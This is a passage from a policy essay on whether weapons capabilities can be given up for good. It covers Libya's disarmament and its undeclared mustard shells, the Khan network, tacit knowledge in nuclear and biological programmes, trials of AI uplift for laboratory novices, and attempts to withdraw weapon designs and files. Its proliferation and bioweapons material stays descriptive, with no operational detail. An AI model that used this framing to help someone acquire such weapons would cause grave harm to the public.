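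Sanctions and the wish for trade are consistent with the longer history of Libya's decision. Gaddafi wanted foreign investment in Libya's oil and an end to its isolation. In 2003 Libya also accepted responsibility for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the victims' families. But sanctions had been in force for years, so they cannot explain why Libya let the experts in in October 2003. The seizure of the *BBC China*'s cargo explains the timing much better, because it showed Gaddafi that the Americans knew about the programme and could intercept its supplies.

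The programme's poor prospects made it easier to give up, but Gaddafi may not have known how poor they were. If he believed the five-year estimate, he thought he was surrendering a real chance of a bomb. Libya also kept buying parts while it negotiated, possibly because the programme had supporters with their own interests in it. Braut-Hegghammer mentions radicals in the regime, parts of the military, and officials who allegedly profited from the black-market purchases.

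Most plausibly, Gaddafi had wanted to trade the programme for better relations since the 1990s, and the threat of war and the seizure made him settle for vague promises in 2003. Libya asked for a security guarantee and, like Ukraine, did not get one. Saif al-Islam recalled that his father feared Western powers might one day back an uprising against a disarmed Libya, as they did in 2011. Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman, told the House hearing that Gaddafi had discussed with Ukraine's president how that country gave up its weapons.

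Libya is a fairly weak test of whether holders will give up something they value, because the programme it gave up was far from producing a weapon and its suppliers had just been exposed.

### The shells Libya did not declare

In January 2004 Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It declared about 24.6 tonnes of mustard agent and 3,563 empty bombs, and seemed unusually frank. In October 2003 it had admitted to only 1,500 bombs, but its officials later led the American and British team to more than 2,800 on a desert ranch and another 742 in a garage. The officials said they had not at first believed Gaddafi would go through with disarmament. Libya also declared some 2,000 tonnes of ordinary industrial chemicals that inspectors would have struggled to link to weapons.

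In November 2011, after Gaddafi's fall, Libya's new government disclosed chemical weapons that he had never declared. The OPCW (2012) reports that inspectors verified them in January 2012 and confirmed that artillery shells found with them were also chemical munitions. According to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent*, the new declaration raised the total to 26.3 tonnes of mustard agent, so Gaddafi's declaration had left out about 1.7 tonnes, or 6% of the stock.

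That percentage understates the omission. The mustard that Gaddafi's government declared was in plastic jugs, and its declared bombs were empty, but much of what it hid was already loaded into weapons. These weapons, the last of which Libya destroyed in January 2014, included 517 artillery shells, eight aerial bombs and 45 mustard-filled tubes for bombs, according to the Libya Herald's *Libya destroys all useable chemical weapons* (2014). The 2004 declaration had listed no artillery shells.

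Inspectors could not have found the missing mustard by accounting for precursors, the chemicals from which Libya made its agents. Libya had imported more than 1,400 tonnes of them and had about 850 tonnes left. It had used some of the rest, and some had leaked away, so a discrepancy of 1.7 tonnes would not have stood out in a gap of 550 tonnes. A new government, which had no reason to keep its predecessor's secret, eventually supplied the missing information. It disclosed no hidden centrifuges, which gives some further support to the IAEA's cautious conclusion about the nuclear programme.

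Libya was also slow to destroy the stock it had declared. In 2007 it withdrew from a contract under which the United States would have paid most of the cost of an incinerator. It began destroying the mustard only in October 2010 and had destroyed 54% by February 2011, when the equipment failed and the work stopped. Libya finished destroying the bulk mustard in May 2013, but the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Bulk Sulfur Mustard Stockpile* (2013) still listed 846 tonnes of precursors.

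By 2016 the storage tanks were in poor condition and Libya feared that terrorists might seize the chemicals, so it asked for help moving them abroad. The last of them left for Germany on 27 August 2016. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (Price, 2016) put the amount at nearly 500 tonnes. A German plant finished destroying the chemicals in November 2017, almost fourteen years after Gaddafi's announcement. Libya's centrifuges would still have been in the country when the state collapsed if the United States had left them there for as long.

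### Closing the supplier

Libya's disclosures exposed much of the business that had supplied it. Khan's network provided the know-how, while middlemen ordered the parts from manufacturers and arranged the shipping. The IAEA traced companies and other suppliers in 13 countries, among them Malaysia, Switzerland, Turkey and South Africa. Libya gave inspectors details of its payments, along with computer disks of centrifuge drawings. The drawings shared features with designs inspectors had seen in Iran, so the evidence from Libya also helped them investigate Iran, another of the network's customers.

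If one buyer does not take delivery of equipment, a supplier can sell it to another. After UN sanctions interrupted Libya's early-1990s deal, much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen it there and received some of it. If Libya had disarmed then but the network had kept operating, some of the centrifuge parts meant for Libya would still have gone to Iran. Shutting down a supplier cuts off every customer that depends on it, including those that nobody has yet identified.

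It also lengthens rebuilding time, most of all for states with little industry. Libya kept its yellowcake and its scientists, but the scientists had never built a working enrichment plant, and the country could not make rotors or uranium gas. It would have needed a new seller to start again. South Africa, by contrast, had made its own HEU and kept it. Knowledge makes rebuilding easier only for those who have it, and Libya had mostly bought equipment without learning how to make or run it.

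Closing the network only partly contained what it had spread. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan pardoned him but put him under house arrest. Some of the equipment meant for Libya had never arrived, and the IAEA was still looking for one consignment that August. Members of the network also had weapon designs in electronic form, which are much easier to copy than a centrifuge. Iran had already learned to make its own centrifuges, so losing Khan as a supplier could not stop its programme as it could Libya's.

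## Practical skill: whether a capability can be lost through disuse

Libya could buy centrifuges, but it had few people who knew how to make them work. If such skill disappears when nobody uses it, a former holder cannot resume where it stopped, even with every document intact. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used this idea to challenge the belief that nuclear weapons cannot be "uninvented". MacKenzie reprinted their article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

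### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but could not teach through written instructions. Their argument about nuclear weapons has four steps:

1. Designing and making the weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as the kind that people can write down.
2. Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, and decays without practice.
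3. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would have this knowledge any more.
4. Later builders could copy the surviving documents but would have to create the skill afresh, which need not be any easier than it was the first time.

The world would then have partly uninvented the bomb, in the sense that a state could still build one but would have to reinvent much of it.

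The first bomb took far more practical work than physicists had expected. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first staffing plan, in autumn 1942, called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The basic physics was fairly well understood from the start, and much of the extra work was engineering.

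MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the weapons laboratories. The designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but said these only approximated what happens in an explosion. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured yield came within 25% of it. Where the programs fell short, they relied on judgment, which younger designers learned by working with older ones. One man tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully competent. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

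These witnesses had an interest in claiming that nothing could replace experience, because many weapons designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and the claim helped their case. But the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to praise the programs.

If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been much faster than the first, especially when they had a design to copy.

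| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | Extensive contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No sign of it |

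The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for it. When the chief designer, Yuli Khariton, requested 70 people to copy the bomb, officials asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, but its team still struggled with practical problems and changed the design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and took several years to master it.

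The times in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken by itself. The first tests outside the United States also seem to have all succeeded, which would be surprising if designers could not learn the essentials without a teacher.

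The early tests at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, come closer to isolating the effect of skill. Livermore opened in 1952 with access to the country's fissile material and to Los Alamos's written data, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. But Livermore had chosen an unfamiliar design, and it might have succeeded in copying an existing one.

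### What a second builder already has

Ford points out that a second builder knows the bomb is possible, and that would remain true however long production stopped. Britain's test in 1952 helped convince French leaders that the bomb was not only for superpowers. Later programmes also knew which approaches had worked, so they did not have to pursue as many at once as the Manhattan Project had.

Equipment can also take over what people once did by hand. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. Laboratories at first needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now they can buy a machine. In weapons work, computers do calculations that once occupied rooms full of people. Some of the skills that machines have not replaced also survive in the nuclear power industry and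 in conventional arms manufacture.

MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that Iraq bought much of the equipment it needed, and relevant computer programs, but still had no practical weapon design by 1991, about fifteen years after it started. A shortage of skilled people was one of the main reasons. But Iraq also had other setbacks, since Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981 and it failed to obtain some of the electrical parts it wanted. The case shows that good equipment is not enough, but not how much skill it can replace.

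The strongest objection is that a modest weapon needs less skill. Most of the designers in the interviews had worked on compact, powerful warheads that left little margin for error. A state content with a heavy, inefficient bomb might manage with much less experience. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and added that South Africa had, to some extent, done this.

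This concession matters for reversal because South Africa later disarmed. A state can recover its material and its skills at the same time, so rebuilding takes roughly as long as the slower of the two. A state that must enrich uranium from scratch may have time to retrain its engineers meanwhile. South Africa kept its uranium, so its rebuilding time depends much more on skill. But its simple weapons required relatively little skill, and some of its former weapons staff stayed in related work.

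A loss of skill would also have to be worldwide to have its full effect, because as long as one country trains designers, another can try to hire them. Dennis cites reports that Iran brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers about detonators. The two-generation timescale in the original argument therefore applies only if every nuclear power has stopped training designers.

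These objections reduce the argument mainly to one about delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a state down and gives others a better chance to notice what it is doing. They accept that disarmament would also require governments that no longer wanted the weapons and control over fissile material. Dennis similarly calls a lack of skill in new programmes a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without experienced people will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which leaves time for diplomacy or sanctions.

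In *Repairing Credibility* (2012), the sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke studied American weapons scientists after the Cold War. When nuclear testing ended, the laboratories based their confidence in the arsenal more on simulation and on experiments without a nuclear explosion. Knowledge that loses its old basis may therefore change form instead of disappearing, as long as someone keeps funding the work, which a disarmed state would have much less reason to do.

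Simulation can also hide a loss of skill. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing between 1958 and 1961, and older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their colleagues came to trust the computer programs more during the pause. When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of their weapons. A former holder with an old archive and no tests could overestimate its readiness in the same way.

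### Fogbank

The United States lost the ability to make a classified material code-named Fogbank while it still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Fogbank is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until the late 1980s, then stopped because it had made enough. About a decade later, the government decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more.

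In March 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of how workers made Fogbank. Almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. The agency, which runs the weapons plants, had to build a new facility and work out the process again. The problems cost an extra $69 million and contributed to a delay of about a year. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008.

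Better records would have helped but might not have been enough. Los Alamos later reported that the original process had depended on something the workers had not recognised as important. They could not have written it down or taught it deliberately, and the new team discovered it only by investigating why its product differed from the original.

Fogbank shows that a state can lose a production skill in about twenty years, well short of two generations, and that a determined one can recover it within several years. But the United States had a large budget, surviving samples and a working weapons industry, and it was missing only one material. A state that had closed its whole complex might face many such gaps at once, and some would appear only after it had fixed others.

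### Skill in past biological weapons programmes

Skill could matter more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, because there are fewer other obstacles. A biological weapon needs no enrichment plant, and the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses are published. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined the Soviet, American, Iraqi and South African programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She found that results depended on whether experienced people worked together for long enough and whether managers let them share what they knew. Money, documents and live cultures did not ensure success.

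Secrecy made practical skill harder to pass on. The Soviet Union divided its work among separate organisations and restricted contact between them, so scientists often could not learn from colleagues who had solved the same problem. When it moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the plant needed experienced people and years of further work as well as written procedures. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientifically trained members, but its attempts to spread disease in the early 1990s are not known to have made anyone ill.

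Lack of skill may not have been the decisive obstacle in all of these failures. Aum used a harmless strain of anthrax, for example, and bad management can ruin a project with competent staff. The Soviet programme eventually produced weapons on a very large scale. As with nuclear weapons, a shortage of skill delayed a state with enough resources and patience, but it may have stopped a small group that lacked both the time and the organisation to overcome it.

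### Whether AI can replace the teacher

The uninvention argument depends on tacit knowledge passing mainly from person to person. An AI model that could guide a beginner through laboratory work would weaken the argument. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But answering such questions does not require steady hands or the ability to see that a culture is unhealthy.

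In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the hands-on part directly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without a teacher, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without the safety filters that normally block some biological questions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

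| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing human cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

On the trial's main measure, the three core tasks, the difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner on average. Its members also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. After the trial, the researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no benefit, but a very large average benefit is unlikely for these users and models.

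The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people completed the core tasks. Experts and forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would do so. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Biologists usually learn to grow cells from an experienced colleague, and the researchers had expected beginners to find it hard. Yet more than half of the trial's internet group, which had no AI, managed it alone, and people who used AI more did not do better at it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People can evidently learn some tacit knowledge from video, so a skill can survive the loss of everyone able to teach it if someone has filmed it. Completing all the core tasks was much harder, and the models often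 gave AI users wrong DNA sequences and suggested unsuitable materials.

The work was easier than a real attempt would be, because the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. However, the models are now more than a year old, and later ones may make fewer errors of the kind that held these beginners back.

Evidence on newer AI systems comes mostly from computer tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports a study in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biological computer tasks as those with only the internet. It describes the evidence on physical laboratory tasks as mixed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial comparing how well the company's Beam model and a rival, Kimi K3, helped beginners plan biological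 work. The trial included no laboratory work, and its results were not statistically significant. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Other developers are building AI systems that guide beginners as they work at the bench. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system from researchers at Stanford and Princeton. A camera in a pair of goggles watches the user's hands, and the display warns of a mistake before the user makes it. This addresses a weakness of the models in the 2025 trial, which could usually help only if a beginner knew what to ask or thought to upload a picture. Establishing how much LabOS helps would take a trial like that of Hong and colleagues.

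These trials are only indirect evidence of how long a state would take to rebuild a weapons capability. A former weapons state would normally start with trained scientists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions than a beginner can. AI could therefore save it more time than the 2025 trial suggests, although the state would still need materials and practice. Estimates of rebuilding time based on the slow programmes of the past are probably too long for the future, particularly in biology, where a small team does not need a large plant whose construction might be detected.

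## Written knowledge: attempts to withdraw designs, sequences and files

Unlike skills, which fade without use, written knowledge lasts as long as someone keeps a copy. South Africa could destroy most of its weapons documents because, as far as anyone knows, they had never left the government's hands. Withdrawing a document is much harder once outsiders have it. Governments have tried to withdraw an article on the hydrogen bomb, an encryption program, files for a printable gun and the Khan network's weapon designs.

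### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from public sources and interviews, without access to classified documents. The magazine wanted to show that official secrecy kept citizens out of the debate without protecting the country. It refused the government's offer to rewrite the article without the secret parts. On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the US government had never before censored a publication on national security grounds.

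Later that month Warren issued a longer-lasting injunction against the technical passages. The government argued that facts from public sources can become secret once somebody has selected and combined them correctly. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren largely accepted this. He relied partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who testified that the public literature did not contain the article's main design concepts. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some approaches that don't work. In the late 1930s, for example, French physicists working on the chain reaction had overlooked a seemingly elementary point, and nobody noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb in 1979,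 so Warren thought it was worthwhile even just to delay others.

It then emerged that the government had declassified two reports by mistake, and that they had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them contained all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb. Librarians removed the reports once officials noticed the error, but Warren could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had already read them. In June he upheld the injunction anyway, ruling that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain.

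Warren also dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculation. He quoted an earlier case to point out that readers trust a claim much more when it comes from someone in a position to know. This was a good reason to distinguish Morland's article from the others, but it also counted against the lawsuit, because the government had told everyone that Morland was right by going to court.

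The case also prompted other people to work out the same design. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter on the subject by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer. The government abandoned the case after other newspapers had published the information, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine ran the article in November, after the court orders had delayed it by less than seven months.

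Since then, only India, in 1998, and North Korea, in 2016, have joined the countries that claim to have tested a hydrogen bomb, and many experts doubted both claims at the time. Nobody has shown that either country learned anything from Morland's article. This fits Warren's view that industry and expertise were the main obstacles, but it also suggests that the article was less dangerous than he feared.

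### Encryption software and printable guns

A reader of Morland's article would still have needed a weapons industry to make use of it, whereas PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting messages, needed only a personal computer. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it in June 1991 and let people copy it freely. It soon spread abroad over the internet.

US law then treated strong encryption as a munition, which nobody could export without a licence. The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key, since each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. The government readily approved exports with keys of 40 bits, which allow

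2^40 ≈ 1.1 trillion keys.

In 1995 a French student broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using computers at several institutions. PGP had used 128-bit keys since 1992. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values, far too many for such a search.

The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. By then people around the world were using PGP. The export rules did not cover printed books. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to recreate a newer version legally. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

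The controls had some effect on companies, which had more to lose than anonymous users. For several years American software firms sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weak encryption. This slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, but it also weakened security long afterwards. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, so attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

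The US government moved much faster against the first widely known printable gun. In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that opposes gun control, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made almost entirely of plastic. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether export controls applied. The group complied, but by its own count people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. Copies were also available on file-sharing sites that ignored the order.

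Suppose the government had somehow persuaded 99.9% of those people to delete the files. About 100 copies would have remained, and any one of them could have supplied everyone else again. For even a 50% chance that no copy survived, the probability p of any one person keeping theirs would have had to satisfy

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.5

which makes p about 1 in 144,000. When WHO persuaded 73 of 75 laboratories to give up smallpox virus, it greatly reduced the number of places where an accident could happen. Deleting the same share of the copies of a popular file would achieve almost nothing.

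The lawsuits over the gun files lasted for years. In 2018 the government settled with Defense Distributed and agreed to let it publish the files, but a federal judge in Seattle blocked the arrangement after several states objected. Meanwhile, anyone who wanted the files could find them elsewhere. The order had targeted the design for the Liberator, which was a poor weapon. When police in New South Wales printed and tested two in 2013, one burst. Other people have since improved on the design.

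### The Khan network's weapon designs

The people who created PGP and the Liberator wanted everyone to have them. Smugglers sell their copies and so have a reason to keep them scarce, which might make a file easier to withdraw from smugglers than from the public. The Khan network's digital weapon designs are the best-documented test of this.

In 2004 Swiss investigators seized computers and papers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had supplied Khan's network and also worked for the CIA. The encrypted files contained designs for nuclear weapons. David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, reported in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) that these weapons were smaller and more advanced than the 1960s Chinese warhead whose plans Libya had bought. The designs would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were struggling to make a warhead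 small enough for their missiles. Pakistan, the presumed source, denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss government secretly ordered officials to destroy everything seized from the Tinners, including all copies. The president, Pascal Couchepin, announced this the following May and said the aim was to keep the material from terrorists, as Crail reported in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. IAEA staff oversaw the work. In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz put the amount at about 900,000 files from more than 80 computer drives.

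The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, has access to secret documents. Its investigation shows how a government can fail to find copies even in its own offices. According to the committee's section of the *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), an annual report to parliament, officials took until the end of December 2007 to collect the files from various federal agencies. But in the spring of 2006 the police had photocopied their final report on the case, with 39 binders of attachments, to save prosecutors the work. The prosecutors were short of space and put the copies in their archive. The prosecutor in charge of the case did not know about them until he found them on 16 December 2008, months after the destruction was supposedly complete. The order had also missed copies that reached two federal courts during appeals.

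The binders contained 103 pages of weapon designs, or 58 without the duplicates. Swiss officials argued for the next few months about what to do with them. The justice ministry warned that in the wrong hands the pages could lead to nuclear weapons and endanger millions of lives. An IAEA expert who examined them told the committee's president that they did not contain everything needed to build a weapon. Both statements can be true, because an incomplete design can still save a capable state years of work, but the ministry did not mention how much else a builder would need.

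The IAEA advised that a state without nuclear weapons could keep such documents for a criminal case but not afterwards, and that destroying them was the safest way to prevent further access. It declined to store them. The committee, the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, accepted that Switzerland could not keep the designs forever, but thought a sovereign state ought to be able to guard fewer than a hundred pages until the trial ended. In its earlier report, *Fall Tinner* (2009), it had judged the original order disproportionate. The government had known about the designs for sixteen months before it considered the risk they posed. It had also never discussed an American suggestion to give them to a nuclear power, which would have let Swiss prosecutors go on using them.

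Crail quotes a diplomat who suspected the real aim was to erase evidence of the Tinners' work with Western intelligence agencies. According to Albright and Rietz, the government gave the order under American pressure and hoped the prosecution would collapse without the evidence. Instead, the Tinners pleaded guilty in 2012 to helping Libya's weapons programme, partly because enough copies had survived for prosecutors to rebuild their case. Swissinfo reported in *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* that the justice ministry destroyed the remaining pages after the case ended.

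The government could not destroy anything outside Switzerland. Prosecutors had shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA. Investigators reportedly found the advanced design on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and several other cities. An IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received it, and asked how anyone could recover the files without knowing who had them. In September 2008 the IAEA reported that members of the network had held substantial information on making nuclear weapons, some of it more recent than a related document found in Iran. According to Dawn's *Dr Khan network suspect tipped off CIA*, Swiss prosecutors opposed Marco Tinner's release on bail because they feared he might still have information on building bombs. Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that the Tinner family was still suspected of having designs.

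No inspection could have established whether other copies existed, because inspectors cannot account for files as they can for uranium, and copying a file often leaves no record. Investigators must rely on what the people involved admit and on traces such as emails and access logs. The Swiss government destroyed much of that evidence along with the designs. The seized computers were one of the best places to look for clues to who had any other copies, so destroying the drives may have made it harder to withdraw the designs completely.

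### Horsepox and the smallpox repositories

When the Federation of American Scientists urged *The Progressive* and the government to settle out of court in 1979, it warned that the same conflict could arise over other technologies. It suggested that genetic engineering might someday reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published".

Nine years later, in *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, Fenner and his colleagues considered such a possibility for smallpox. They discussed whether it would be wrong to make the virus extinct on purpose, and whether it would really be extinct if laboratories still held its complete DNA as cloned fragments. They wrote that molecular biologists could even rebuild the virus from the fragments with considerable, "albeit misguided", effort. The same clones had made it easier for laboratories to give up the virus, and had helped persuade South Africa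 to destroy its stock.

In January 2018 Ryan Noyce, Seth Lederman and David Evans reported that they had made infectious horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not infect people, but it is closely related to variola virus. Noyce and Evans did the experiments at the University of Alberta, at a cost of $100,000 according to a headline in *Science*. Tonix, a small American company that hoped to develop the virus as a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, judged the scientific case for such a vaccine weak and the business case even weaker.

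Experts disagreed about how much the publication mattered. Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* (2018) that it made smallpox technically easier to recreate and that the benefits did not justify this. Thiel took the concern seriously in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) but saw no major change in the likelihood that smallpox would return. Noyce and Evans acknowledged in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018) that the approach would also apply to variola virus, but said the work was still difficult and required advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. They had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but their account fits the evidence that laboratory skill is hard to acquire from documents.

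Nobody seriously tried to withdraw the horsepox paper. The researchers had told WHO about their plans and asked four Canadian federal agencies to review the manuscript before publication. Afterwards, the US government and companies that make DNA to order looked for ways to strengthen their checks on customers' orders, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Inglesby wanted stricter oversight before such experiments begin, when there is not yet anything to withdraw.

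Older rules already restricted variola DNA. WHO recommends that nobody outside the two repositories hold more than 20% of the genome, and possessing the virus is a crime in Canada and some other countries. Noyce and Evans prefer rules like these, which restrict the product rather than the technique, but they report that most biologists have never heard of the WHO guidelines. The rules apply to physical DNA, but the virus's genetic sequence has been public for decades and cannot be recalled.

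The synthesis changes what the two repositories can achieve. When WHO set out to consolidate the virus, anyone who wanted it had to obtain a vial, so guarding every vial would have kept it from everyone. The repositories can still prevent accidents and keep the virus from people who could steal a sample but not make one. They cannot keep it indefinitely from a skilled and well-equipped team. Noyce and Evans conclude that no disease-causing organism can be eradicated forever. That is true in the sense that someone could recreate the organism, but smallpox has stayed eradicated as a disease for almost fifty years, and recreating the virus would be much harder than thawing a vial.

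Both sides of the argument over destroying the last smallpox stocks can cite the possibility of synthesizing the virus. Supporters of keeping the stocks can argue that synthesis is another way smallpox could return. Supporters of destruction can reply that the loss would no longer be irreversible, because scientists could recreate the virus if they ever needed it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because nobody would want to wait for a difficult synthesis during an outbreak. But an outbreak would itself supply live virus, so the stocks matter mainly for work done beforehand.

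### When withdrawal is worth trying

Written knowledge nearly always remains once it has spread, consistent with the third premise. Whether someone can use it depends on how many copies are out of reach and what else they need.

| Material | Copies out of reach when the authorities acted | What a user needs besides the file |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | Probably few, but two secret reports had been on open shelves | An atomic bomb to set it off, a large industry and skilled staff |
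| PGP | Many, in several countries | A computer |
| Printable gun | About 100,000 downloads | A 3D printer and ammunition |
| Khan network's designs | Unknown, in several countries | Plutonium or HEU, and people able to make the parts |
| Smallpox virus sequence | Public worldwide | A specialised laboratory and advanced training |

Withdrawal works best when few copies exist, but the authorities rarely act that early. They stepped in before publication only in the case of *The Progressive*, and even then other people soon reached the same answer independently. A short delay can still be useful if a government uses it to secure materials or prepare defences, but the government must know in advance which document matters. Going after a document publicly also alerts people that its contents are genuine and worth finding.

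Guarding scarce materials usually achieves more than searching for copies of a file that is of little use without them. Libya had papers on weapon design for about two years before it renounced its programme, but the IAEA concluded in 2008 that it could not design or make the components. The Khan network's surviving files are most dangerous in a state that already has HEU or plutonium, and nearly useless to someone who has neither. For the same reason, South Africa added more to the time it would need to rebuild its weapons by closing its enrichment plant than by destroying its documents.

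PGP had no such second barrier, because anyone with the file and an ordinary computer could use it. Once copies had spread, the government could only discourage companies from distributing it. The weights of a released AI model are closer to PGP than to a bomb design, although running the largest models requires much more expensive computers.

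## Whether reversals last: broken promises, regret and return

Former holders usually keep some of their knowledge, and some keep skilled people or even material. If the fourth premise is right, sooner or later one of them will want the capability back. Some have had strong reasons to. Russia invaded Ukraine after promising to respect its borders, and Western air forces helped to overthrow Gaddafi less than eight years after he renounced his programmes. Neither Ukraine nor Libya has built a nuclear weapon since. But five other countries that border Russia have reclaimed the right to anti-personnel landmines, which are much simpler weapons.

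### The breach of the Budapest assurances

After Russian forces seized Crimea in 2014, Ukraine asked for the consultations provided for in the Budapest Memorandum. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, declined to attend a planned meeting in Paris, according to *Clinton Trusted Russia on Ukraine. Trump Can’t Make Same Mistake with Putin* (Averre, 2026). Pifer told Averre that the Ukrainians had asked during the negotiations what Washington would do if Russia broke its word. The Americans replied that they would not send the 82nd Airborne, an army division that deploys at short notice, but that they "will do things". They never discussed in detail what they would do, because Yeltsin accepted Ukraine's borders. Leonid Kuchma, who signed the memorandum for Ukraine, says he could not have foreseen how Russia would change under Vladimir Putin.

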